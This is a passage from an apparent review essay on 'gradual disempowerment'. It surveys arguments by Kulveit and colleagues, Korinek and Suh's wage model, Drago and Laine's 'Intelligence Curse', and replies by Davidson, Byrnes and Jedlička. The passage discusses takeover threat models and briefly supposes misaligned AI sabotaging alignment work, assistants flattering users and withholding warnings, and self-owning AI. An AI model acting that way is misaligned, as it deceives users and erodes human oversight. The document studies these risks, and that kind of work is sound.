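In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. AI companies might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or suppliers might stop making goods that use many resources and earn little. If people's incomes rose fourfold while the price of energy rose tenfold, they could afford less than half as much energy as before. Entertainment, meanwhile, might be almost free because AI could produce it cheaply.

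Labour's share of income stayed about the same when earlier machines replaced workers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could be different because those machines took over only narrow tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person still has to decide which sums to do. AI may learn to do both, which would leave displaced workers without more complex jobs to move into.

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to automate quickly for several reasons. Companies that delegate more to AI will make decisions faster than their rivals. A developer can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power, whereas an engineer takes years to train. Employers must follow safety rules and make social security payments for human staff, but face few such costs for AI. People may also stop learning skills that they expect machines to take over, which makes human workers scarcer and automation more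 attractive. Kulveit and colleagues think that companies with strict human oversight might become uncompetitive, but they do not estimate what oversight would cost. Christiano and Critch had no such estimate in 2021 either.

### How wages could rise and then collapse

The paper includes a chart in which wages grow for a time and then collapse before machines can do every task. It is a simplified drawing inspired by simulations in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, by the economists Korinek and Suh (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task a person can do.

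Korinek and Suh divide all work into small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computing power a machine needs for each. Machines or people can do any task below a certain level of complexity, and only people can do those above it. This level rises steadily. The tasks complement one another, so doing much more of one cannot easily make up for doing too little of another.

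Automation then affects wages in two ways. Machines produce more in the tasks they take over, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable and raises wages. But workers also crowd into fewer tasks, which lowers the value of each additional worker. The gain outweighs the effect of crowding at first, but this later reverses.

If Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, labour stays scarcer than capital as long as

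K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ),

where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. With ten units of capital per worker, this holds until machines can do ten elevenths of all tasks, or about 91 per cent. Beyond that point some people do the same tasks as machines, and a worker earns exactly what a unit of capital earns.

The table applies the model to this case, with capital fixed. It assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so tasks can replace one another only to a limited degree. Until machines can do 91 per cent of tasks, output per worker is Y = 1/(Φ²/10 + (1 − Φ)²) and the wage is Y²(1 − Φ)². Both start at 1.

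| Share of tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages peak when machines can do about 70 per cent of the tasks, then fall, mostly after 80 per cent. An observer at 60 per cent would see rising wages and might conclude that automation was good for workers. Korinek and Suh give an example with stronger complementarity, in which wages rise for longer and then drop by about 85 per cent.

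In practice the amount of capital would not stay fixed. Automation makes machines more profitable, so investors build more of them, and this makes labour scarce again. Wages therefore depend on a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of the race:

- Some tasks always remain too complex for machines, and automation proceeds at its traditional pace. Wages rise forever.
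- Machines can do everything within 20 years. Wages rise at first and collapse before automation is complete.
- Machines can do everything within 5 years. Wages collapse sooner.
- AI automates many tasks in a short burst, but a long tail of difficult ones remains. Wages collapse and then recover once investment catches up.

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the model, warns that wages may fall even if full automation never comes, and the fourth version explains this warning. If full automation does come, wages in the model collapse however much people save. The figures of 5 and 20 years come from a 2023 guess by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, and the model does not test whether any tasks will remain impossible to automate.

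The model supports the disempowerment argument less than the chart suggests. Its single representative household owns all the capital and does all the work, so when the wage in the table falls back to 1, the household's total income is 11, its highest level. A wage collapse disempowers people only if they own little capital or lose control of what they own. With fixed capital, the wage also never falls below its level before automation. A further fall in the model would require something like a shortage of land or minerals, and Korinek and Suh find that such a shortage worsens the outlook for wages.

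### Culture without human hosts

Kulveit and colleagues describe culture as a collection of ideas, customs and beliefs that compete and spread. Some, such as recipes and ways of settling disputes, spread because they help the people who adopt them, while others spread by exploiting people's weaknesses. All have needed people to carry them, which has limited the harm they can do. A creed that ruins its followers tends to disappear when their community loses out to others.

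If AI systems also create ideas, pass them on and respond to them, a creed could outlive the people it harms. The paper's early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. Users could then make another company's model behave like Sydney with a few lines of instructions.

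Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that Sydney did little harm. Its spread shows that a pattern can pass between AI systems from different companies without anyone intending it. But it also spread largely because people found it fascinating, so it is not evidence that an idea can spread without human interest.

AI could also speed up cultural change. A company can already test two versions of an advertisement and keep the one that gets more clicks. AI systems could test far more versions and might find persuasive messages faster than people learn to resist them. Societies needed years to become wary of mass spam and social media recommendation algorithms.

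The cultural argument depends less on competition than the economic one does. Suppose a lonely woman chooses an AI companion because it is patient and always available. If her friends make the same choice, she will have fewer people to talk to, and the companion will become more attractive to her. Each companion is intent aligned, since it does exactly what its user wants, but together they have made human company harder to find.

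Kulveit and colleagues compare humanity's possible future under relative cultural disempowerment with the position of Indigenous peoples in North America. Many Indigenous artists have better tools and wider audiences than their ancestors had, but their cultures have little influence on the states they live in. Under absolute cultural disempowerment, people would understand the world mainly through networks of AI systems, which would use them in cultural conflicts they could not follow.

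It is hard to say when a culture has drifted from what people want, because culture also shapes what they want. The woman with the AI companion, for example, may come to prefer it sincerely. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty but argue that one can still ask whether a culture is good for people's welfare. Answering that question requires a judgement about welfare that people in the changed culture might not share.

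### States that no longer need their citizens

Governments rely on citizens for taxes, and a government that needs skilled workers has a reason to educate them. Kulveit and colleagues credit the need for skilled workers with helping to turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies within two generations. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, governments would have less reason to invest in people or listen to them.

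Governments also need people to enforce their decisions. Police officers and soldiers can refuse an order, and a ruler who harms their families risks a coup. AI could replace many police officers and soldiers, and could predict protests and stop them before they grew. Judges and officials use discretion when they apply the rules. If AI wrote and interpreted laws, those laws might become too complex for anyone to understand without AI.

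Better alignment of individual AI systems makes this part of the problem worse. A soldier can protect a crowd by disobeying an order to fire on it, but a drone that is perfectly intent aligned with its government would obey. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments will want AI partly because it does not challenge authority out of personal conviction, and also because it makes administration cheaper and rival states will use it.

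In the relative version of disempowerment, people still vote and public services may even improve, but politicians rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, what to write in them and what the existing law means. In the absolute version, the state pursues its own survival and treats people as a threat or a source of delay.

### How a remedy can shift the burden

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections through which the economy, culture and the state can keep one another in check, as when governments regulate companies, can also spread harm. For decades, tobacco companies used their money to influence both the law and public attitudes to smoking. Attempts to repair one system can also place a heavier burden on another, and their main example of this is state redistribution.

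Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $70 billion of it from taxes on workers. A month-long general strike costs the government about $6 billion, so it has a strong reason to negotiate. After automation, it collects the same $100 billion from AI companies and pays $60 billion of it to citizens, who no longer have jobs. A strike now costs the government nothing, and if citizens protest, it can withhold their payments for a month and save $5 billion.

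Government payments to citizens solve the economic problem, since everyone can buy food. But they also give the government power over its citizens while the citizens lose power over it. People then rely on the state staying democratic as its reasons for doing so weaken. Similarly, a government that protects people from manipulative AI gains more control over what they may read. Giving voters more power over the state, however, leaves it more exposed if AI has manipulated the voters.

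The size of the shift depends on how a government redistributes. Citizens who received shares in AI companies would not depend on officials for a monthly payment, but they would still need courts to protect their property.

### What this adds to Critch's argument

Gradual disempowerment resembles a RAAP, a process among many agents that tends to the same outcome whichever agents carry it out. Institutions that resist AI lose out to those that adopt it, even if nobody conspires and each system does its own task well. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch and Russell's description of the Production Web and say it matches their own scenario. They also quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50 per cent chance that people would gradually cede control to AGI and die out as a result. In 2021 he had put the chance of a similar outcome at 10 per cent or more.

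The paper's main addition is an explanation of why institutions have served people so far, which is that institutions have needed them. Parts of this explanation are older. Alexander's plantation owner and the companies in the Production Web also treat people well only while they need them. Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to armies, tax offices and ideologies, and argue that changes in each make the others harder to resist.

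In May 2025, Raymond Douglas, a co-author of the paper, objected to reading it as a claim about competition alone. In the post *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (Raymond D, 2025), he pointed out that technology can make people self-destructive without giving anyone a competitive advantage, as some drugs do. A world government could regulate competition between companies and states, but its own officials might still buy votes and flatter their superiors. If he is right, Critch's proposal to reduce competitive pressure would solve only part of the problem.

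Christiano had asked in 2021 how the owners of automated companies would lose their claim on the profits if the companies' AI systems were aligned with the owners. The new premise gives a partial answer. A share is worth something only while courts and police enforce the owner's rights, and a state that no longer needs shareholders' work, taxes or cooperation has less reason to respect those rights. Even if the AI systems stayed aligned with the owners, a government could take the shares away. Douglas expects that property rights will not protect human influence by default, and notes that many existing models assume they will.

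However, if the officials who took the shares had AI systems that obeyed them, a small group of people would rule everyone else. That would be a disaster for most of humanity, but humans would still be in control. For everyone to lose control, the officials would have to lose it too, and Christiano could ask how that would happen if their systems were aligned.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI systems may work too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise, and that some may effectively own themselves. Critch raised the supervision problem in 2021, and Christiano replied that an aligned system would not keep control against its principals' wishes. That reply still applies. Self-owning AI requires people to let machines hold property, which governments could forbid.

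They also cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital does not preserve power when technology advances quickly. His example is the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. The comparison fits people whose wealth is in a declining industry. But Christiano's shareholders own the automated companies, so they would be in the aristocrats' position only if new companies kept overtaking theirs.

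In a podcast interview with Duvenaud, Wiblin also raised the case in which humans own and operate all AI systems. Duvenaud thinks a personal AI perfectly aligned with its user would not be enough, because ordinary competition would still create a race to the bottom. Such a race can harm owners, as it harms the owners of Alder and Birch, but only while they fail to agree on how to end it.

The new premise therefore best supports the claim that people who own little could be disempowered. They have influence now because others need their work and cooperation, and they could lose that influence even if every machine obeyed its owner. The argument that the owners would also lose control still depends on the claims about oversight and bargaining that Critch and Christiano had debated.

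### The Intelligence Curse

Three months after the paper, Drago and Laine (2025) made a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays that focused on the people who would hold power. They named the problem after the "resource curse", the tendency of countries with valuable natural resources to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with diverse economies. A government funded by oil has little financial reason to build schools, and Drago and Laine expect governments and companies funded by AI to have the same incentives.

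Drago and Laine expect companies to replace their staff from the bottom up. Companies would first stop hiring junior employees, because an AI system can do the work for a fraction of the cost. Later systems would replace the managers above them, and eventually a few companies may run without any human employees, though Drago and Laine say this last stage is their most speculative. They also expect money to buy more power than before, since anyone with enough of it could hire any number of excellent AI workers. People without capital could then no longer rise through talent.

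Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average government's revenue in the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30 per cent of the Norwegian government's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. If AI companies came to provide a share similar to oil's in other countries, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse was taking hold.

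Oil states are the nearest thing to a test of the claim that states serve people because they need them, and the results are mixed. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than 8,000 dollars per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had had the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison Drago and Laine quote, explain the difference by arguing that rulers who fear a revolt spend more on welfare.

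Norway did better than either. It had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than 300,000 dollars per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but fairly strong democracies did not.

These cases suggest that ending a state's economic dependence on its people is dangerous but does not settle the outcome, and that today's democracies might fare better than most oil states did. Drago and Laine reply that AI would be a stronger curse than oil. Oil runs out, which gives governments a reason to develop other industries. An oil state also still needs human soldiers and officials, whom AI could replace. AI surveillance and armed drones could remove the threat of revolt that seems to have helped Oman's citizens.

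Drago and Laine expect people to control the powerful institutions "at least for a while". This makes their argument easier to defend than the claim that all of humanity would lose control, because they do not need to explain how owners and officials would lose control. In their best default outcome, everyone lives comfortably but nobody can move up socially. They mention extinction only as the worst case.

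### Proposed remedies

Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment. They group the possible measures into four kinds.

One proposed response is to measure how much influence humans are losing. Economists could track AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Other researchers could track how much popular culture people still make, or how complex laws have become. These measures would matter most during relative disempowerment, when ordinary economic statistics would look good.

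Another approach is to limit AI's influence. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of property, and tax AI revenue to support people and human work. These rules reduce the benefits of AI, so the stricter they are, the more companies gain by evading them. Countries that adopt them may also fall behind, and the strongest economies could end up being those where people have the least power. For these reasons, Kulveit and colleagues consider such limits mostly temporary.

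Slowing automation has a similar cost in the wage model. It can help workers considerably, but society gives up a growing fraction of its output. Korinek and Suh also consider reserving some jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges. With enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even after machines were able to do everything.

The third kind of measure strengthens people's influence through faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI output that people can understand, and AI delegates that argue for individual people and are fast enough to keep up with other AI systems. The fourth is research on what the paper calls "ecosystem alignment", keeping a whole society of people and machines in line with human interests. Kulveit and colleagues say that researchers do not yet have a convincing picture of what success would look like.

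Drago and Laine put more weight on spreading AI widely. They want defences against AI catastrophes, so that governments have less reason to centralise power out of fear, and they want stronger democratic institutions. They also want developers to build AI that makes people more productive, and later AI that answers to individual users.

Wide ownership would protect people from a small ruling group, but more parties would have to agree on any limit. Shulman's optimism in 2021 depended on a few governments being able to impose a slowdown, so wide ownership could make races harder to stop.

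Douglas published a list of follow-up projects, most of them open problems. He asked for histories of how groups lost power, including the British aristocracy and Indian rulers under the East India Company. He wanted models in which property rights can fail, and simulations of hundreds of AI agents to study how ideas spread among them and whether groups can escape bad but stable arrangements. He also asked how gradual disempowerment would interact with other risks. For example, a single national AI laboratory might reduce racing but make a coup more likely.

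Douglas and three of his co-authors also mentored GideonF's project *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (2025), which examines how people could lose power permanently even if they can still shut AIs down. AIs that people can shut down would not be prepotent in the 2020 report's sense.

Of these ideas, Douglas most wanted someone to develop indicators of disempowerment and rules based on them. He thought that red tape would fail in the long run but was "pretty crucial in the short term". Like Drago and Laine, he also wanted developers to build AI that complements people, for instance by testing how well a person and an AI system work together. A LessWrong commenter on his post doubted that this would achieve much, because full automation would still arrive, only slightly later. Douglas agreed that it probably would, but argued that the period in which people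 with AI outperform AI alone is an especially good time to do useful work, so it would be worth extending.

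## Objections to gradual disempowerment and the replies

Tom Davidson, a researcher who worries more about AI-enabled coups, wrote one of the most detailed replies to Kulveit and colleagues, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (Davidson, 2025). He accepts that people will stop earning wages. He also accepts that a creed has so far had to keep its followers alive and productive to last, and that AI could remove this limit. But he doubts that all of humanity would lose control as a result. He thinks the convincing versions of the story either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power.

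### Advisers who tell the truth

Kulveit and colleagues assume that people will fail to stop gradual disempowerment even though it harms nearly everyone. Davidson thinks the people with the power to stop it would do so. A few states and AI companies lead the field, and he estimates that dozens of people control them. If their AI systems are aligned, each of them can ask a truthful and extremely capable assistant where things are heading. They will also deal with one another for years, which makes cooperation easier.

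Shulman made a similar point about governments in 2021. Davidson could not see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would end up powerless. At worst, he wrote, they could sit in bunkers while their AI delegates competed, then control whatever the delegates won.

Davidson also thinks a slow process leaves time to respond. People may notice a coup or a machine takeover only when it is too late, so he thinks researchers should work on those now and turn to gradual disempowerment once they can watch it happen. Companies could also use that time to set millions of AI systems to work on alignment at more than 100 times human speed. Roughly aligned systems would make progress and produce better aligned successors, while badly misaligned ones might sabotage the work, as in the familiar takeover story. Gradual disempowerment requires systems in between, which do not seek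 power but do not quite serve people either. Davidson suspects this condition would not last unless alignment keeps getting harder as systems become more capable.

Some replies accept that the advice would be good but doubt that people would take it. In the LessWrong discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, Steven Byrnes, who was torn on the question, proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which holds that an AI system cannot make an unwise person wise by satisfying their preferences, because those preferences conflict. Suppose a minister's assistant warns her that automating the tax office will leave voters with little influence in thirty years. She wants voters to keep their influence, but she also wants to win the next election and not to hear about this again. If the assistant drops the subject, it has obeyed her, and the later loss of influence does not mean that it was misaligned.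 Byrnes thought that Christiano tended to wrongly infer misalignment from bad results like this.

A developer could build assistants that give more weight to the wishes a person would still endorse after reflection. But Byrnes pointed out that the wisdom would then come from the developer, and that the assistant would be changing its user's mind by design. That is awkward for anyone who wants to keep people in charge of AI.

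Davidson also tried to build a case against his own view, in which companies stop offering truthful advice. In this scenario, customers prefer assistants that flatter them and their political side, so companies sell those. The companies don't want to admit this, even internally, and eventually their own managers rely on flattering systems too and nobody hears the warning. He found the story more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. AI systems have to be accurate where users can check them, and he thought this accuracy might carry over to subjects users can't check. Companies could also keep a truthful system for their own use.

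Other leaders may hear the warning and take the risk. One of Kulveit's co-authors imagined people accepting a deal that makes them rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI takes over. Each person who accepts puts pressure on the rest, who need power in the short term to have any later. Davidson considered a smaller bargain, in which a group raises its relative status by 5 per cent over twenty years but also raises the later risk of catastrophe by 1 per cent. If twenty groups each took it and the risks were independent, the total risk would be about 18 per cent, and their gains in status would cancel out. He expected most people to refuse, because they would know they could live very long and comfortable lives.

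Leaders who want an agreement still have to verify it, and Davidson himself describes the obstacle. Before one country's AI system can trust another's, it has to inspect the other's training data and code, but the other country will refuse because the inspector might pass on what it learns. The co-author added that the parties also have to divide the gains from cooperation, usually with no clearly correct way to do so.

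Humans may keep some control over the future even if most people ignore good advice. Another commenter on Kulveit and colleagues' paper adapted Christiano's argument that people who care about the long term can keep their share of influence by copying whatever strategy works for their rivals. If only 1 per cent of people followed good advice, human control over the future might fall a hundredfold, but it would not keep falling.

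The adviser objection is stronger against predictions of extinction than against predictions of relative disempowerment, since people need little wisdom to see why they should avoid extinction. Davidson conceded that advisers could more plausibly fail to warn people enough about a future that was merely much worse than it could have been.

### Owners, taxpayers and consumers

Kulveit and colleagues infer that people lose economic influence when human wages collapse. Davidson questions this, since the income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If the law let AI systems earn wages, competition among cheap copies might push those wages down to the cost of the computing power the copies run on, leaving them nothing to save. If AI wages stayed higher, governments could tax AI income at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people. Owners would not need to understand the new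 economy, because AI systems could invest for them as fund managers do now.

He reasons similarly about culture and politics. AI may produce most films, songs and arguments, but people with money will decide which to consume. Those who fall for addictive products will visibly do badly, and others will copy those who choose better. In politics, everyone could have an AI system representing their interests.

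Kulveit replied under Davidson's post that property and taxes both depend on a state to enforce them. Davidson asked why that would be more true after automation than it is today. A co-author answered that people who can still work can recover from a theft. Suppose a woman earns 40,000 dollars a year in wages and 10,000 from her savings. If the government seizes the savings, she loses a fifth of her income. If she instead has no job and lives on 50,000 a year from investments, she depends completely on the same law to protect her, and a seizure of the investments takes all her income.

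Davidson suggests reducing this dependence by having the state give everyone money from AI taxes, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. At a 5 per cent return, a grant of 200,000 dollars would pay 10,000 dollars a year. People would still depend on the state not to take the grant back.

Ordinary people may also struggle to buy the right assets. The co-author noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their AI advisers were. Another commenter answered that the same laws restrict AI systems at least as much, so the laws give machines no advantage. Davidson concluded that the barrier favours the few people who are allowed to invest. The barrier is therefore a good reason to expect a small group of human owners, but not ownership by machines.

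The co-author did not accept that competition would keep AI systems poor. Companies also face competition, yet some make profits, reinvest them and gain lasting advantages. A business run by machines could also blur the line between what it consumes and what it invests, which would make it hard to tax. Davidson thought this was a distinctive way for an economy to shift towards the preferences of AI systems. But it requires those systems to have aims of their own and some control over money. Another author, commenting on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, expected AI systems to gain rights, and thought that denying them rights would be the first safeguard to fail.

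Kulveit objected that culture largely forms consumers' tastes, so those tastes are not fixed. He gave the example of anonymous Twitter accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan with hardly any economic power, that influence a billionaire more than ten million times richer than they are. Davidson replied that humans would own the systems that produce culture. This reply is weak because, as Kulveit pointed out, humans already own the companies that produce clickbait. Davidson's better point is that people who followed an idea that left them helpless would lose money and status. This limits how harmful a popular idea can become, but only while people's wealth still depends on how they behave.

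Kulveit also doubted that formal power keeps its value. Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from officials who have collected customs since about the 13th century. The king once had a large say in the rates and could spend the money, but he no longer has either power. A commenter under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objected that kings did not lose these powers peacefully. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and later drove out James II, and British kings gave up much of the rest after the French had executed Louis XVI. The commenter thought this looked more like AI systems overthrowing some governments by force, after which the others surrender, than gradual disempowerment.

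The dispute rests on the premise that institutions look after people because they need them. A commenter on a later essay by Kulveit asked why, in that case, modern economies support so many people who contribute nothing to them. Another replied that people care about their relatives, but that societies have also subjected such groups to genocide and eugenics. There is evidence for both points. Someone with advanced dementia has no bargaining power, but she may have children who work, pay taxes and vote. Her care shows that affection matters, but not that it would be enough once her children had no bargaining power either.

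Ownership weakens the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, and it makes starvation much less likely for anyone with savings. It does little for people who own nothing, and the prediction that they would lose influence still holds unless a government acts.

### Assuming that another system still works

Those commenters were responding to Kulveit (2025), *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*. Kulveit compares critics' arguments to a shell game, in which a swindler moves a pea between cups so that it is never under the cup the victim picks. A critic who hears that automation may cost people their economic power answers that the state will redistribute income. But the state may stop serving citizens whose work and taxes it no longer needs, so the critic usually appeals next to democratic culture. If AI then shapes culture, the critic returns to consumers and their spending.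 Each answer may be reasonable on its own, but each assumes that another system has not changed.

Davidson's argument about culture has this form, since he expects people to keep their cultural influence *if* they keep their wealth. But he also asked, conversely, why the three systems would not keep one another good, given that they start out good.

Whether the losses level off depends on how much of its loss each system passes on. Suppose automation reduces people's influence over the economy by 10 per cent, and each system passes half of any loss to the next. People then lose 5 per cent of their influence over the state, 2.5 per cent over culture, and a further 1.25 per cent over the economy. The losses shrink with every round, and the total for the economy levels off at about 11.4 per cent. If each system instead passes on 1.2 times its loss, those three figures become 12, 14.4 and about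 17.3 per cent, and the losses keep growing. Critics and defenders can agree on which connections exist between the systems and still expect opposite results. Kulveit and colleagues show that such connections exist but do not estimate their strength. They do give a reason to expect a large first shock, which is that the need for human labour would weaken in all three systems at about the same time.

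Kulveit uses "flinches" to describe people's tendency to turn away from the argument when they meet it. He points to careers and funding that depend on established ways of thinking about AI risk, and guesses that fewer than ten economists take the problem seriously. Commenters offered more ordinary explanations, namely that readers have little time, that most grand theories about AI and civilisation are bad, and that many people hear a short summary and simply disagree. One said that the best remedy would be to work through detailed trajectories, such as what a particular state might look like in five years. This seems right, because a detailed story would expose the assumption behind each reply, while a critic's motives do not show that the critic is mistaken.

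### Ordinary misalignment or rule by a few

Davidson guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment has been solved is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He therefore treats gradual disempowerment as a useful way of looking at those two dangers rather than as an important danger of its own. He does consider one route to concentrated power distinctive because, unlike a coup, it needs no plan to take power. The elite might end up with nearly all the power just by letting markets run while everyone else becomes irrelevant.

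A commenter on Kulveit and colleagues' paper made the same point by asking for a simple story that ends with AI systems settling the stars with values no human endorses while the last people starve. The commenter could not see how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, or why no politician would win an election by promising to feed people instead of building gold statues of AI gods.

Kulveit replied that the critics were using too strong a definition of "aligned". If it means that a system does what its developer wants and approves, and settles conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't terrible, he thinks aligned systems could still disempower people. If it means that the system carries out what humanity would want after ideal reflection, he agrees that they could not. He also expects institutions to align their systems with the institution itself, not with the person in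 charge. The American government's systems would then serve the state as a whole, and its officials would end up approving decisions they had not made. Systems loyal to the president personally would instead turn the republic into a dictatorship, and he expects both the state and its citizens to fight that.

Davidson asked why the officials would not see this coming and change the systems' goals, and why a system loyal to the state would not pursue the state's formal purpose of protecting its people. These are fair questions, because a legislature can change the rules that a tax office's AI system follows as long as its members understand those rules and can pass a law. Kulveit's scenario requires this process to fail too. It might fail if the members rely on the same systems to understand the law, but he does not show that they would be unable to get a second opinion.

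The co-author who wrote about hundred-year deals defended the paper differently. He said that current systems are not aligned anyway, and that people might deliberately build AI that seeks power and hand control to it. He also expected safe systems to perform much worse than unsafe ones, so competition would stop companies from using a solution that researchers had already found. Davidson would rightly call this misalignment, but a better alignment technique would not help on its own, because companies would not adopt it. The remedy would have to include a rule that binds competitors, as Critch argued in 2021.

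In the discussion under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one participant called current technical plans "necessary but not sufficient". Another replied that corrigibility, roughly the property of an AI system that lets people correct it, would solve exactly this problem. But being able to correct your own system doesn't let you correct a competitor's, which was the difficulty with the three hospitals' assistants.

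Whichever label is right, misalignment becomes more dangerous when people lose their economic importance. A commenter under Davidson's post said that if people remained indispensable, even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic. Another participant agreed, and noted that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens. One of the paper's authors said that one reason to study gradual disempowerment is that it makes an AI takeover more likely, much as racing does.

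Rule by a few might not protect everyone else. The co-author who had raised the problem of stolen savings suggested that each oligarch or government might find some form of successionism attractive, the view that AI should take over from humanity as it now exists. They might, for example, replace people with simulations of humanity's best moments, which would use fewer physical resources. Davidson replied that supporting everyone now alive would be extremely cheap for such an economy, provided that there were limits on how many children people had. The low cost is a reason to expect most people to survive, but they would have no right to that support and would depend on a small group being willing to spend that small amount on them.

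No one in these exchanges could measure the odds. One commenter under Kulveit and colleagues' paper put the chance of gradual disempowerment or extreme concentration of power at about 40 per cent, and the chance of a direct AI takeover at about 10 per cent after precautions. The 40 per cent figure combines the two outcomes that Davidson wants to separate. If his objection is right, it is less likely that all humans lose power, and so extinction is less likely too. But most people would be no less likely to lose their influence, and that loss would be harder to reverse in one respect, because the people who could restore it would be the ones who had gained from it.

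### Whether losing power would be bad

On the day Kulveit and colleagues announced the paper, Matthew Barnett asked in a comment whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might be good from an impartial point of view. Groups often lose relative power as economies grow and technology improves. The industrial revolution reduced the aristocracy's relative power, and most people do not regret it.

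Aristocrats lost power to other people, but many kept their houses, incomes and legal rights. The example shows that relative disempowerment can be tolerable, at least for a group that remains protected by law, but it is not evidence that absolute disempowerment would be.

Davidson argues more narrowly that it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to AI systems that are both aligned and more capable than people, because people are often selfish and incompetent. If anything, this objection makes gradual disempowerment more likely, because people persuaded by it would hand over control sooner, and some might do so before anyone had established that the systems were aligned.

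### Resistance, conflict and differences between countries

Critics so far argue mostly about incentives. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that the scenarios leave out most of what sociologists know about how societies respond to new technology. He concentrates on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues and on Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms. He says both include only positive feedback, which reinforces the risk, and omit the negative feedback that would slow it down. He regards this as a form of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and society adapts.

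Jedlička's charge is a little too strong. Kulveit and colleagues describe governments that regulate companies and citizens who protest, but they expect AI to weaken those governments and AI policing to contain the protests. Jedlička is more convincing when he says that they pay little attention to how organised opposition forms and what it can do.

Jedlička proposes several mechanisms that could redirect the process. People respond to their beliefs about what a technology means, whether or not those beliefs are true, so a forecast of mass unemployment can change politics before anyone loses a job. Such beliefs can then lead people to organise. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs or fortunes depend on the AI industry, and an opposing movement of people who have lost work or autonomy. He sees early signs of the opposing movement in hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training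 data and the Writers Guild of America's 2023 campaign for rules on AI.

Early choices can be hard to undo. The American Civil War helped settle which of more than twenty railway gauges the United States would use, and Jedlička expects decisions about open or closed AI models to have similarly lasting effects. He also expects countries to differ, since the European Union's social protections may soften the loss of jobs, while China's government can restrict both the technology and public debate about it. This conflicts with Kulveit and colleagues' claim that disempowerment would be global.

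Some people may become attached to AI companions and defend them. Others may show reactance, the urge to win back a freedom that someone seems to be taking away. A child who grows up with a robot carer might respond either way, and Jedlička expects such differences to contribute to the larger political conflict.

Together, these mechanisms could produce what Jedlička calls a *social singularity*. This is a break in social life that people cause because they expect a technological singularity, the supposed threshold beyond which AI transforms the world. The break can come before that threshold. It must be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so ordinary protest or regulatory delay does not count. A prediction of disempowerment might therefore frighten people into preventing it.

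But resistance has often failed. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička cites both as evidence that people will resist, but concedes that their direct effects were often short-lived. He thinks today's displaced workers may do better because many are skilled professionals who can organise.

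People's power to resist would depend on when they acted. In the earlier example of a general strike, the cost to the government falls from about 6 billion dollars to about 3 billion once automation has halved what workers pay in tax, and eventually to nothing. People therefore have the most power while the harm is still small and the benefits are obvious. Kulveit and colleagues could accept every mechanism on Jedlička's list and still argue that the opposition will come too late. Resistance could even speed up the process if it frightened a government into replacing its police officers with machines sooner.

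Jedlička does not claim that resistance would win. A failed revolt may strengthen the existing order for decades, and he accepts that the gradual scenario could unfold for a long time before unrest interrupted it. To stop the process, a movement would have to win in the countries that lead in AI, or win elsewhere and then survive competition with them. Even a partial victory that let people in one large country keep their jobs and votes would make the outcome less than global, and it would give others an example to copy and somewhere to go.

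Jedlička's critique thus counts most against the prediction of a smooth, unopposed decline and the claim that the decline must be permanent. It is weaker against the prediction that institutions will need people less, which he hardly disputes. Conflict could make extinction more or less likely, since it can stop a dangerous technology or turn it into a weapon. He leaves later research to specify when one mechanism outweighs another, so his paper doesn't estimate the likelihood of any of the paths it adds.

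## Evidence on competition and human control

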